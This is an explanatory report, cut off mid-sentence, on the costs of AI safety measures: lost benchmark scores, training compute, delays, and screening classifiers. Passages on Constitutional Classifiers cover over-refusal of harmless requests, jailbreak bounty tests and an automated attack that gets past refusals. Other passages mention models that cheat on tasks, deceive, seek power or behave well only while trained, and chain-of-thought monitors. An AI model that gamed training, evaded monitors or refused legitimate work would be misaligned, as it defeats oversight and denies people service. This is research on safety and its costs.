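# Whether safety measures for AI impose large economic costs

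## What the cost of making AI safe consists of

Companies that build AI try to prevent harm by training chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, running software that screens what users type, delaying releases until testing is finished, and completing the paperwork that laws require. The safety tax is the extra cost of a safe AI system over an otherwise similar unsafe one. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance in this cost, as well as money. Many writers call it the alignment tax. Alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, which is narrower than safety, but the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

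*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. Yudkowsky's early version, in *Aligning adds time* (2017), concerned only time. He compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same ideas and similar computing power, and proposed that the careful one would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if it took ten, at least twelve. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, supported by analogies with space probes, hospital equipment, nuclear plants, and NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line.

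EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises a 2020 talk in which Christiano distinguished two responses to the extra cost of aligning AI, or the "alignment tax". One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual companies and governments to bear it or by helping groups of them coordinate so that nobody loses by going first. The other is to reduce it, by speeding up work on the kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. The second response succeeds once the tax is low enough that developers pay it willingly.

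Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by giving language models the same tests with and without a long prompt showing a polite, helpful and accurate assistant at work, and counting any drop in score. On coding problems, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest. A prompt is about the lightest safety measure there is, though, and the team warned that heavier ones might still impose a tax.

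### How developers build and run a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The work has three broad stages:

- Developers train the model by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while the model picks up patterns from an enormous collection of text, images or sound.
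- They then adjust it, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly.
- Finally they serve it: they combine the model with filters and a user interface and run it every time somebody asks a question.

Inference compute, the computing power used in the last stage, has become a larger part of the cost because newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Safety work can add cost at any of the three stages. Developers may remove dangerous material from the training data, pay people to rate answers, or check each answer before it reaches the user.

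### Five kinds of cost

Lost performance is the cost that researchers have studied most. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defined this alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as the gap between the scores of an aligned model and an unaligned one on the same task. For example, a model might write slightly worse translations after safety training. Because benchmark points are hard to convert into money, Leike proposed measuring how much more inference compute the aligned model needs to reach the old score. The tax is 100% if the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, and 20% if it needs the second answer on only one task in five.

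A safety measure can also use extra computing without making the answers worse. For example, a company might check every conversation with a classifier, a smaller model that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous. The company has to pay for the chips that run the classifier, though users may never notice it.

Delay costs money when customers are ready to pay for a model that its developer is still testing. Leike reported that aligning GPT-3, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations, took OpenAI about nine months. Later the company could do it in about three because it could reuse much of the data and code.

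Lost uses are the legitimate things that people can no longer do with a system. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious restrictions hindered some harmless work. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike called this only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

The remaining cost is compliance work, such as an engineer spending a week documenting tests for a regulator or a lawyer checking the document. Only work the company would not have done anyway counts toward this cost, and that is getting harder to identify. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily, while a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements. A law that requires a framework adds less cost for a company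 that has already written one.

Other authors divide the total differently. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asked whether a safe system can match its rivals on performance, cost and date. Leike also divides the total into three parts, but groups researchers' pay, computing and human raters under "development". None of these schemes lists legal work separately, perhaps because very little AI safety law existed at the time.

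### When the cost falls, and on whom

Some of these costs arise once and others recur with every answer. If a company spends $50 million developing a safety technique, the cost per answer is half a cent over 10 billion answers and a twentieth of a cent over 100 billion. A classifier that adds 5% to the computing for each answer still adds 5% after 100 billion answers, unless engineers find a more efficient design. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model built on GPT-3, cost roughly 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, one-off costs shrink as a share of the total as models grow, and recurring costs deserve more attention.

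The developer's cost also differs from society's. When a customer leaves a cautious company for a rival, the company loses the whole sale, but society loses much less, because the customer still gets the service (possibly a more dangerous one). When a model refuses a harmless medical question, the person who asked bears most of the loss. When a safety measure prevents an accident, the benefit may go to people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call a cost or benefit to such outsiders an externality.

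Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked through the mechanism in a mathematical model with one AI provider and several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider earns access fees and pays for computing and its own safety work. The client firms pay the fees, do further safety training of their own, and suffer the losses when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. A client's cost per unit of output is

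c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective number of examples used in safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how much imperfect training costs, and β sets how fast training helps. With β at one half, a firm needs four times as many examples to halve the second term, so each further improvement is dearer than the last.

In this model, the provider gains from a safer product only by negotiating higher fees, and its clients keep part of the gain. The provider may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, or for the industry and consumers together. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the system less useful, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. Including them would probably widen the gap between private and social interests, because a disaster harms many people who are not party to any contract.

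### Three claims in dispute

Some people think safety measures put a developer at a disadvantage and let less careful rivals take the market. Leike argued that if several companies have equally capable models and one charges 10% more because of its safety measures, customers who can switch easily will leave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this argument to the contest between the United States and China, and describes the safety tax as a "computational and temporal burden" that racing developers choose to minimise. Its evidence includes the closure of safety teams at major laboratories, which fits the claim but could have other causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes it as a familiar result in economic models that racing puts pressure on safety, and tries to calculate how much.

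People draw opposite conclusions from the claim that safety is a drag. Writers on catastrophic risk use it to argue for coordination, so that no careful developer has to fall behind. Some policymakers and investors use it to argue for fewer safety demands. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (AE Studio, 2025) places US Vice President JD Vance near this second group, after he used a summit in Paris to shift the talk from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity". It also reports that David Sacks, the administration's lead on AI, praised the change. Tsoy's model complicates both conclusions. In the model, competition among the client firms generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each firm pays for its own accidents. Whether competition erodes safety seems to depend a good deal on who pays for accidents.

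AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, argues that investment makes safety cheap, and compares this to the fall in the price of solar panels. The drop from nine months to three at OpenAI is a small example of such a saving. But Leike cautioned that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and that savings on the old ones will not carry over. AE Studio also has a stake in the answer, since it calls for more public and private funding for research like its own.

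The most optimistic claim is that safety pays for itself. AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) uses the term "negative alignment tax" for cases where a safety measure makes a system more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which leading laboratories adopted because customers prefer the result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), large models with this training beat plain ones on virtually all capability tests. One reader objected that this compares RLHF with a raw model that nobody has trained to be helpful. Compared with a model whose raters reward helpfulness and ignore harm, training for harmlessness probably still makes the model less useful, mainly because it refuses some requests. AE Studio replied that RLHF improves a model far more than a few refusals take away. That is a fair description of the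 whole package, but it doesn't establish what the safety part costs on its own.

A second reader accepted that safety research might make AI more useful on average but argued that this was not enough, because the cheapest way to build a very powerful safe system could still take longer than the cheapest way to build a dangerous one. AE Studio conceded the point.

### How the tax can change with capability

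Part of this disagreement comes from treating the tax as a single number. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested treating it as a function that gives, for each level of capability, how much safety a technology needs to avert the danger.

He began with two simple cases. In the first, engineers find a solution once and can then apply it cheaply, as with fire-resistant building materials. Required safety spending rises until they find the solution and then levels off. In the second, the problem grows with the technology, so spending keeps rising. In computer security, for example, each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Most real problems mix the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but every message that uses them carries a little extra data.

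The next step is to measure capability and safety in the same unit, such as the total dollars invested in each so far. The safety tax is then required safety spending divided by capability spending. These invented figures show how it might move:

| Total spent on capability | Total safety spending required | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | 2% |
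| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1,000 billion | $60 billion | 6% |

Between the second and third rows, developers spend $50 billion more on capability and must spend $49 billion more on safety. Between the third and fourth, they spend $900 billion more on capability but need only $10 billion more for safety. A company that planned for a 2% tax based on the first two rows would be badly short of money at the third.

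Cotton-Barratt thought the height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax. A tax that never passed 0.1% would be fairly easy to bear, while having to spend 1,000 times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious cooperation. Next he ranked how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the level at which the tax settles. The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept, because a stricter limit on risk requires more safety spending at every level of capability. The curves for different limits lie close together when a problem is well understood, but they may lie far apart for AI. If they do, two people can disagree about the size of the tax simply because they tolerate different risks.

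He expected a peak because safety should cost less at either end of the curve than in the middle. A technology with little power needs little protection. Once a technology is fully mature, researchers have nothing important left to discover about making it safe, and only the running cost of known safeguards remains. In between, developers have to pay for unfinished research on top of those safeguards. He allowed that there could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if the safety research finished early.

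For AI he placed the peak at mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, those better than people at intellectual work but not yet overwhelmingly so. On the general argument, such systems could do great damage while much of the research on controlling them was still undone. He also expected AI's curve to be unusually changeable, since a particular advance in AI can alter the trade-off between safety and capability. Leike's arithmetic on automated research shows one way this could happen. If AI systems did the alignment work for the next model at 1% of that model's development cost, and safety precautions made those systems eleven times as expensive to run (a tax of 1,000%), the work would still come to only 11% of the development cost.

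Where costs peak is a forecast, and the argument for it does not show how high they would rise. If the forecast is roughly right, even sound measurements of costs on weaker models are a poor guide to costs in the most expensive period.

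## The cost of training models to behave safely

Researchers can test the same model before and after safety training, which makes this part of the safety tax easier to measure than most. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

where both scores come from the same tests of general ability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 64.33 to 57.30, a tax of 7.03 points. On general-knowledge questions the tax was 1.5 points, and on PhD-level multiple-choice questions the score did not move, so the tax was zero. In return, the model's score for resisting harmful requests rose from 44.83 to 90.48.

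One round of training therefore produced several different taxes, and any average of them depends on which tests the researchers picked.

### InstructGPT and the first repair

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2022, when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). It hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs from best to worst. It then trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 until its answers scored well with the reward model.

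The new model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. These are the scores of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few solved examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
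| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the repair. Ordinary RLHF rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The team added a third term:

objective = reward − β × drift + γ × fit to original training text

Here β and γ set how much each term counts, and "fit" is the log probability that the model assigns to text from GPT-3's original training data. This term rewards the model for staying good at predicting ordinary text while it adapts to the contractors' preferences. A stronger penalty on drift did not work as well. In experiments on the smallest model, the lost scores did not fully return even when β was 100 times its default value.

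Even the successful repair recovered only part of the loss on DROP when the prompt contained no solved examples. The score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 after RLHF, and mixing in the original text raised it only to 15.23.

Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. That includes the mixing, which doubled the length of the reinforcement-learning run. It excludes wages, data collection and trial runs, which may be why Leike's guess for the whole effort was 5–20%.

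InstructGPT is better evidence of the cost of making a model useful than of the cost of preventing harm. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, the finished model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when the researchers asked for biased and offensive text, its output was rated more toxic than GPT-3's (0.400 versus 0.285 on an automated scale). Training the model to refuse such requests would have been a further step with its own cost.

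### Model size and averaged weights

The AI company Anthropic trained its models to be both helpful and harmless. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, small models scored much worse on a wide range of tests after this training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better when the prompt included no solved examples and about the same when it did. When the team started with models already trained on computer code, the training also improved their programming. Askell and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with a much lighter measure, the long prompt.

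Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that size alone is a poor predictor of how much performance a model loses in safety training. Ordinary safety training lowered instruction-following scores by 5.4 points in their 0.5-billion-parameter model, 3.3 in their 3-billion model, and 7.0 in their 7-billion model. All three are smaller than the models that gained in Anthropic's experiments, so both sets of results can be right.

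To limit the loss of old abilities during RLHF, Lin and colleagues simply averaged the model's parameters from before and after it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). If a parameter was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average sets it to 0.4. AE Studio, summarising the work in *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, reports that this method balanced old abilities against new behaviour better than more complex methods did.

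Averaging a safety-trained model with the original needs almost no extra computing, but it can undo some of the safety training. When Sun and colleagues did this with their Qwen model, its instruction-following score recovered from 57.30 to 61.74, but its score for resisting harmful requests fell from 90.48 to 66.65.

### The tax on reasoning models

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concluded that leading reasoning models often have safety weaknesses at least as bad as those of ordinary models. Developers therefore have good reason to give reasoning models more safety training, but the evidence so far is that crude training can do a lot of damage.

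In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured that damage on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, each a harmful question with an answer to imitate. They trained one version on answers with a short fixed thought followed by a direct refusal, and another on answers with long written reasoning from the SafeChain dataset. They tested the trained models on mathematics and PhD-level science, then asked them 1,000 new harmful questions and had a separate model judge the answers.

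| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40% |
| After SafeChain safety training | 56.31 | 30.80% |
| After short-refusal safety training | 32.49 | 0.80% |

Safety training lowered the model's accuracy by 7.09 points with SafeChain (from 63.40 to 56.31) and by 30.91 points with short refusals. The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model less accurate than it had been before it was trained to reason. The training took very little computing, about 10 minutes on eight high-end chips for the short refusals and 15 for SafeChain, so lost performance was almost the only downside.

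The 7-point figure is less reliable than the 31-point one. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there is a difference of three problems. Results also varied between models. A distilled DeepSeek model lost only 1.01 points on the science test after SafeChain training, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8.08 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Jiang and colleagues, who built SafeChain, had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests.

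Huang and colleagues conjecture that the DeepSeek model lost little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, in a style similar to its own. If they are right, developers could reduce the loss by writing safety examples in the style of the model being trained.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The team's example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, so the answers counted as harmful may include some that few people would find dangerous. The team also added safety training as a separate step after reasoning training, whereas DeepSeek's final stage trained R1 for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time. The experiment shows how much a simple method can reduce a model's performance, and a developer with more data and a better method would probably see a smaller reduction.

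### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since tried to restore models' reasoning ability while keeping them safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes efforts to improve the safety examples and the training method. One method, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. One study of the examples found a better trade-off between safety and reasoning when the examples contained shorter reasoning, although the very short thoughts in Huang's experiment did the most damage. Perhaps the examples need some real reasoning, but not much. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples, and finally trains with verifiable rewards.

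Sun and colleagues propose a method called orthogonal gradient projection. Training changes a model in many small steps, each based on a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every parameter. A step that improves safety may also disturb parameters the model needs to answer factual questions.

Take a model with only two parameters, where factual accuracy depends on the first. Suppose the safety examples call for a change of (3, 4), meaning three units on the first parameter and four on the second. The method removes the part that affects factual accuracy, (3, 0), and applies only (0, 4). Safety still improves, though by less than the full step would have achieved. For a real model the calculation is

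adjusted gradient = g − U(Uᵀg)

where g is the safety gradient and U holds the protected directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The term U(Uᵀg) is the part of g that lies along those directions.

The team found the protected directions using small sets of general examples, and 100–200 per skill were enough in its tests. The directions shift as the model changes, so the team recalculated them every few steps. In one experiment, when the team calculated them only once, the model scored 1.50 on a hard test of factual recall, no better than without the method. Recalculating every five steps raised the score to 3.35.

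The team compared its method with older repairs on the Qwen model:

| Safety training | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.83 | 64.33 | 3.33 |
| Ordinary | 90.48 | 57.30 | 0.79 |
| With averaged parameters | 66.65 | 61.74 | 2.24 |
| With general data mixed in | 70.38 | 53.42 | 3.47 |
| Low-rank | 95.54 | 51.39 | 0.67 |
| With orthogonal projection | 87.37 | 63.03 | 3.61 |

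Projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following but lowered the safety score by about three points. Mixing in general data, a method based on the InstructGPT fix, restored factual recall but lowered the safety score by 20 points.

Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction made from far fewer numbers. Here it produced the most resistance to harmful requests but the worst instruction-following, even though such a small correction might be expected to do less damage. But on a Llama model trained with pairs of better and worse answers, the low-rank version scored 58.99 on instruction-following, while full training scored 41.22. How much low-rank fine-tuning harms instruction-following seems to depend heavily on the training method used with it.

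Null-space constrained policy optimisation is a reinforcement learning method closely related to projection. It allows only safety updates that should leave the model's behaviour on general tasks unchanged.

Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training. The extra time is small and is needed only once.

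When the Qwen model was trained in two successive stages, projection raised the "average gain", the mean percentage change across ten tests of safety and ability, from 33.98% to 42.74%. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement come from factual recall, where projection raised the score from 0.53 to 3.03 out of 100. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests. The instruction-following result is more convincing. Two-stage training lowered that score from 64.33 to 51.94 without projection, but only to 63.96 with it.

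The method protects only skills for which someone supplies examples. When the team supplied only examples of helpful answers, factual recall reached 1.94, compared with 3.35 when they added truthfulness examples. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and neither of the two main models was a reasoning model, so it remains unclear how much projection would reduce the loss in Huang's experiment.

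### Changing what the model reads first

Developers can also act earlier, by filtering the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They found no loss in unrelated abilities, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt, so a developer may need other safeguards. Filtering may also make the model less useful to some legitimate biologists.

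Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried adding text to the training data. They suspected that models learn to deceive people or seize power from the many stories and papers on the web about AI systems that do so. They generated nearly 15 million documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The system chooses well in about half of the documents and badly in the rest. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text.

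The team tested each model with questions that offered one good and one bad choice. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose badly 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%. Adding the good examples, which made up about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%. The good examples also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no matching documents.

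The advantage persisted after both models received the same further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

When Tice and colleagues added examples of AI behaving well throughout training, the average score on seven ability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45. It fell to 0.47 when they added the examples only near the end, and to 0.48 when they filtered discussion of AI out of the training data. They call this a minimal safety tax, but the largest drop is about 8% of the original score, and on a test of physical common sense the score fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the team could not afford to repeat the training runs.

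Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, but a developer would use most of that time anyway to train the model. Adding 1% more text would take roughly 200 more hours, plus the computing needed to write the documents. The version that needs the least computing adds a final stage with less than 0.2% as much text as the main training. Without the special prompt, the model trained this way chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw good examples throughout. Adding only a final stage makes the method practical for a company that already has a trained model.

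The safety test is the weak point, because the model only has to pick the better of two written options. That is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools, and models of this size cannot do such tasks. The method also failed to prevent a known problem in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave more broadly.

### Evidence for a negative safety tax

RLHF is still the best case for the claim that safety measures recover their cost. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with RLHF, to answers from a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time.

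These figures don't show what the harm-prevention part costs, which was the objection a reader raised to AE Studio's earlier post. Anthropic found that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, although its larger reward models handled the two together better than its small ones did.

AE Studio offered further evidence in February 2025, listing ten studies in *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* as examples of alignment work that improves performance. Going by its own summaries, three of them measured safety or alignment:

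- *Aligner* (2024) trained a small add-on model to correct a larger model's answers, which made them more helpful, harmless and honest.
- *Multi-Objective RLHF* (2024) trained for several aims, including harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and beat the methods it was up against on all of them.
- Lin and colleagues' work on averaging found a way to reduce the tax, which is different from showing that the tax is negative.

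*Aligner* also has a running cost, because the add-on model has to process each answer that it corrects.

Six other studies measured only whether a system improved at its task. *Step-KTO* (2025) and a study that trained models to criticise wrong solutions improved performance in mathematics. *Zero-Shot Verification-Guided Chain of Thought* (2025) had models check their own steps in mathematics and common-sense questions. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) raised success on planning tasks. *Shepherd* (2023) produced better critiques of other models' answers, and *RAG-Reward* (2025) reduced factual errors in answers drawn from retrieved documents. The remaining study, *Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), gave developers more precise control over a model's output. This control could help with safety, but the study's summary mentions no test of harm.

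Better accuracy makes a system safer in some settings, such as when people rely on its medical or legal answers, but a system can also become more harmful as its accuracy improves. In Huang's experiment, reasoning training raised average accuracy by 22.64 points and the share of harmful answers from 16.70% to 60.40%. Reporting only the accuracy would have made the training look beneficial.

By AE Studio's account, two of the ten improved both safety and usefulness. That is enough to reject the view AE Studio set out to challenge, that safety measures always make a model worse, but not to support the post's broader claim that alignment has no cost on balance. A looser definition of safety work makes that claim easier to defend, but it also makes it easier for companies to present capability work as safety work.

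### Limits of benchmark scores

A drop in a benchmark score can overstate what customers lose. Ouyang and colleagues found that answering questions and sorting text into categories made up only about 18% of what customers did with OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When the team repaired the losses on standard tests, the contractors' preferences hardly changed. Benchmarks can also understate the loss if a model gets worse at something customers value that no test covers.

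Small differences in benchmark scores are often hard to interpret, and a reported loss of one or two points from safety training may be only noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for the test to separate them well. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

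The safety benefits are at least as uncertain. Sun and colleagues ran an automated attack that searches for wording to get past a model's refusals. It succeeded 82% of the time against the original Qwen model, 32% after ordinary safety training and 26% with projection. That is a real improvement, but blocking the remaining attacks might reduce performance further, or it might require a different kind of protection, such as classifiers that run beside the model.

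The largest uncertainty is whether any of this training would still work in far more capable systems. RLHF relies on people to judge which answer is better, and that gets harder as the work becomes too difficult for them to check. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly face problems that arise only with superhuman systems. AE Studio, though optimistic, says in a footnote that methods like those on its list are highly unlikely to be sufficient for superintelligent systems.

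A more capable model might also recognise that it is being trained and behave well only during training. Tice and colleagues suggest that good examples in pretraining might make this less likely, but they have not tested it. Such a model could have high benchmark scores and a measured tax close to zero even though the training had failed to make it safe.

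## The cost of screening and monitoring models in use

Safety training is imperfect, so developers also check what people ask a finished model and what it answers, which adds to the cost of every conversation. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, a screening system from Anthropic. The company reported that the early 2025 version added 23.7% to inference compute and that its January 2026 successor added about 1%.

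### The first version

Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's Claude model then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The company uses these to train two classifiers, one that screens requests and one that screens answers. They are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

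Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company first built a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat it. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing that Anthropic doubted it was practical.

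The 23.7% figure is for a revised version, which Anthropic tested on Claude with 10,000 machine-written attacks. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a public test that February, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

### How the cost fell

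The successor is cheaper mainly because it reuses work the model has already done. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful.

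*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word). A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

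The probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe leads only to this second check, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users. The probe and the larger classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

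The cost of such a system is

total cost = cost of first check + f × cost of second check

where f is the share of conversations that go on to the second check. In an earlier study of probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used illustrative costs of 0.1% of the main model's computing for a probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. If 5.5% of conversations go on, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. Anthropic keeps the real designs confidential, so this is only a rough calculation, but it shows how a cost of about 25% can become a cost of about 1%.

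Some of the saving came from general progress in running AI models, which developers would probably make without any safety research. Before adding the probe, the team built a two-stage system from two separate classifiers, which cut costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with running one large classifier on everything. A newer, better-optimised version of the large classifier would have cut them by a factor of three on its own.

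The 2026 paper compares the computing used by four systems, with the older design set at 100. The third column below converts those figures into a share of the main model's computing, assuming that the older design adds 23.7%.

| System | Relative cost | Approximate extra computing | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
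| One large classifier reading both sides | 150 | 35.6% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last row is consistent with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference, the cost of screening would drop from $237 million to about $8 million.

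Anthropic measured the published 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4. This difference in models probably explains little of the fall, because the table compares the safeguards with one another. It could still explain some of it, since the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that costs more to run.

The paper's authors all work at Anthropic, and the company produced the computing and refusal figures itself. Outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested versions of the system for weaknesses.

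### Whether refusals and protection changed

Anthropic says that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The comparison is doubtful because the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is how much higher the refusal rate was for the protected model than for the unprotected one in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That difference is about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A conversation can contain many queries, so counting by conversation gives a higher rate even if the classifiers behave identically. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful.

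When the table compares all four systems on one measure, the refusal rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% for the first system to 0.050% for the final one, which refuses slightly more than the two intermediate systems. One query in 2,000 is very few, but the refusals may not be spread evenly. The team found that the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be refused more often than average.

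Despite the savings, the new system is probably harder to defeat than the older design, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness, a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four such weaknesses in the same number of attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding no more than one at that rate would be about 12%.

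The result also depends on who does the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the version with two separate classifiers, but specialists outside the reward programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### The monitorability tax

Classifiers of this kind detect dangerous requests, but developers also want to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, such as cheating on a programming task. They can have a second model, called a monitor, read the reasoning the first model writes before it acts. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from that reasoning what the model is doing.

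In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company measured this with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They fall into three groups:

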